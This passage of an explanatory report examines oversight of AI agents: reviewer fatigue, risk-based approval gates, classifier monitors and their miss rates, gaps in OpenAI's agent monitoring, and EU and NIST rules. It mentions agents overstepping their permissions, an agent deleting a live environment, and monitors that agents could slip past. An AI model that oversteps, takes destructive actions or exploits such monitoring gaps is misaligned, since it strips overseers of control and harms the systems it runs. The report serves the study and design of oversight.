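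*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a person for review can make a system less safe. In an invented example, agents propose 2,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous. One filter sends a person 200 actions, including 80 of the dangerous ones. The person has time to think and refuses half of those 80, stopping 40. Another filter sends all 2,000, and the exhausted reviewer refuses only a tenth of the dangerous ones, stopping ten. The paper's results come from modeling, not tests on people, but in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, refusals of dangerous commands did fall as the prompts mounted up.

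The alternative is to choose which actions to review by their possible consequences. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. It would approve reading a log or restarting one of 50 replicas, but deleting a live environment, as Kiro did, would require human review. If one action in 50 needs review, the 40 agents produce 24 reviews an hour, and one reviewer can spend two minutes on each.

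Someone still has to decide which actions count as risky. When reviewers labeled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement scored 0.52, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. A series of small, reversible actions can also add up to serious damage without any of them triggering human review.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists further options, including review of an agent's plan before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. But a plan for the routine task at PocketOS would not have mentioned a token the agent had not yet found, so approval of a plan should lapse as soon as the agent departs from it. Companies can also watch for tired reviewers by tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out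 of the Loop* suggests.

### Automated monitors and their blind spots

Software can review every action without getting tired. In Anthropic's earlier tests, its classifier for Claude Code wrongly flagged 0.4% of real traffic and missed 17% of real cases of an agent overstepping, according to Resilient Cyber. At 1,200 actions an hour, the 40 agents would trigger about five false alarms an hour, which one person could handle. If one action in 1,000 oversteps, the agents would overstep about ten times in an eight-hour day, and the classifier would miss one or two of those cases.

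A monitor also misses any activity it isn't connected to. Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that OpenAI's system for watching its own agents had not covered all of their activity. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it has since extended the system to every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The company also told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that they have not checked this.

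A company can look for gaps in its monitoring by comparing the number of actions its monitor reviewed with the number its servers and cloud provider recorded. Without this comparison, a lack of alerts can mean either that nothing is wrong or that the monitor is receiving nothing. Google had the second problem when a program removed working switches and the monitoring system removed the tests for those switches.

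### Legal duties and standards

European law will require some of these measures, but not yet. Under the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The overseers must be able to override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state", as quoted by activeMind.legal. Google's 2019 outage shows why the safe state matters, since the network stayed down for hours after engineers halted the maintenance software.

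The list of high-risk uses includes critical infrastructure. The oversight duty for high-risk systems was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed it to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the postponement covers companies that use these systems as well as those that provide them. Both groups must already support their staff's understanding of AI.

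The Act also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness would be little help to someone with 1,200 approvals an hour to get through. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes an uneven division of responsibility for the problem between providers and users.

The oversight duty would have covered few of the cloud incidents even if it had applied at the time. For critical infrastructure, it covers AI that serves as a safety component, and the Act's preamble gives fire alarm controls in cloud computing centers as an example. The preamble also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which probably describes Reddit's autoscaler and Google's maintenance software. An agent that repairs cloud services is AI, but it may not count as a safety component.

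In the United States, NIST is preparing voluntary guidance on agents' identities. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published in February 2026, proposes ways to distinguish agents from people, control what agents may do on someone's behalf, and link each logged action to the agent that took it. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In November, the project was still collecting comments and had released a summary of the responses but no finished guide, according to its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The initial work covers agents that companies run themselves, not those from untrusted outside sources.
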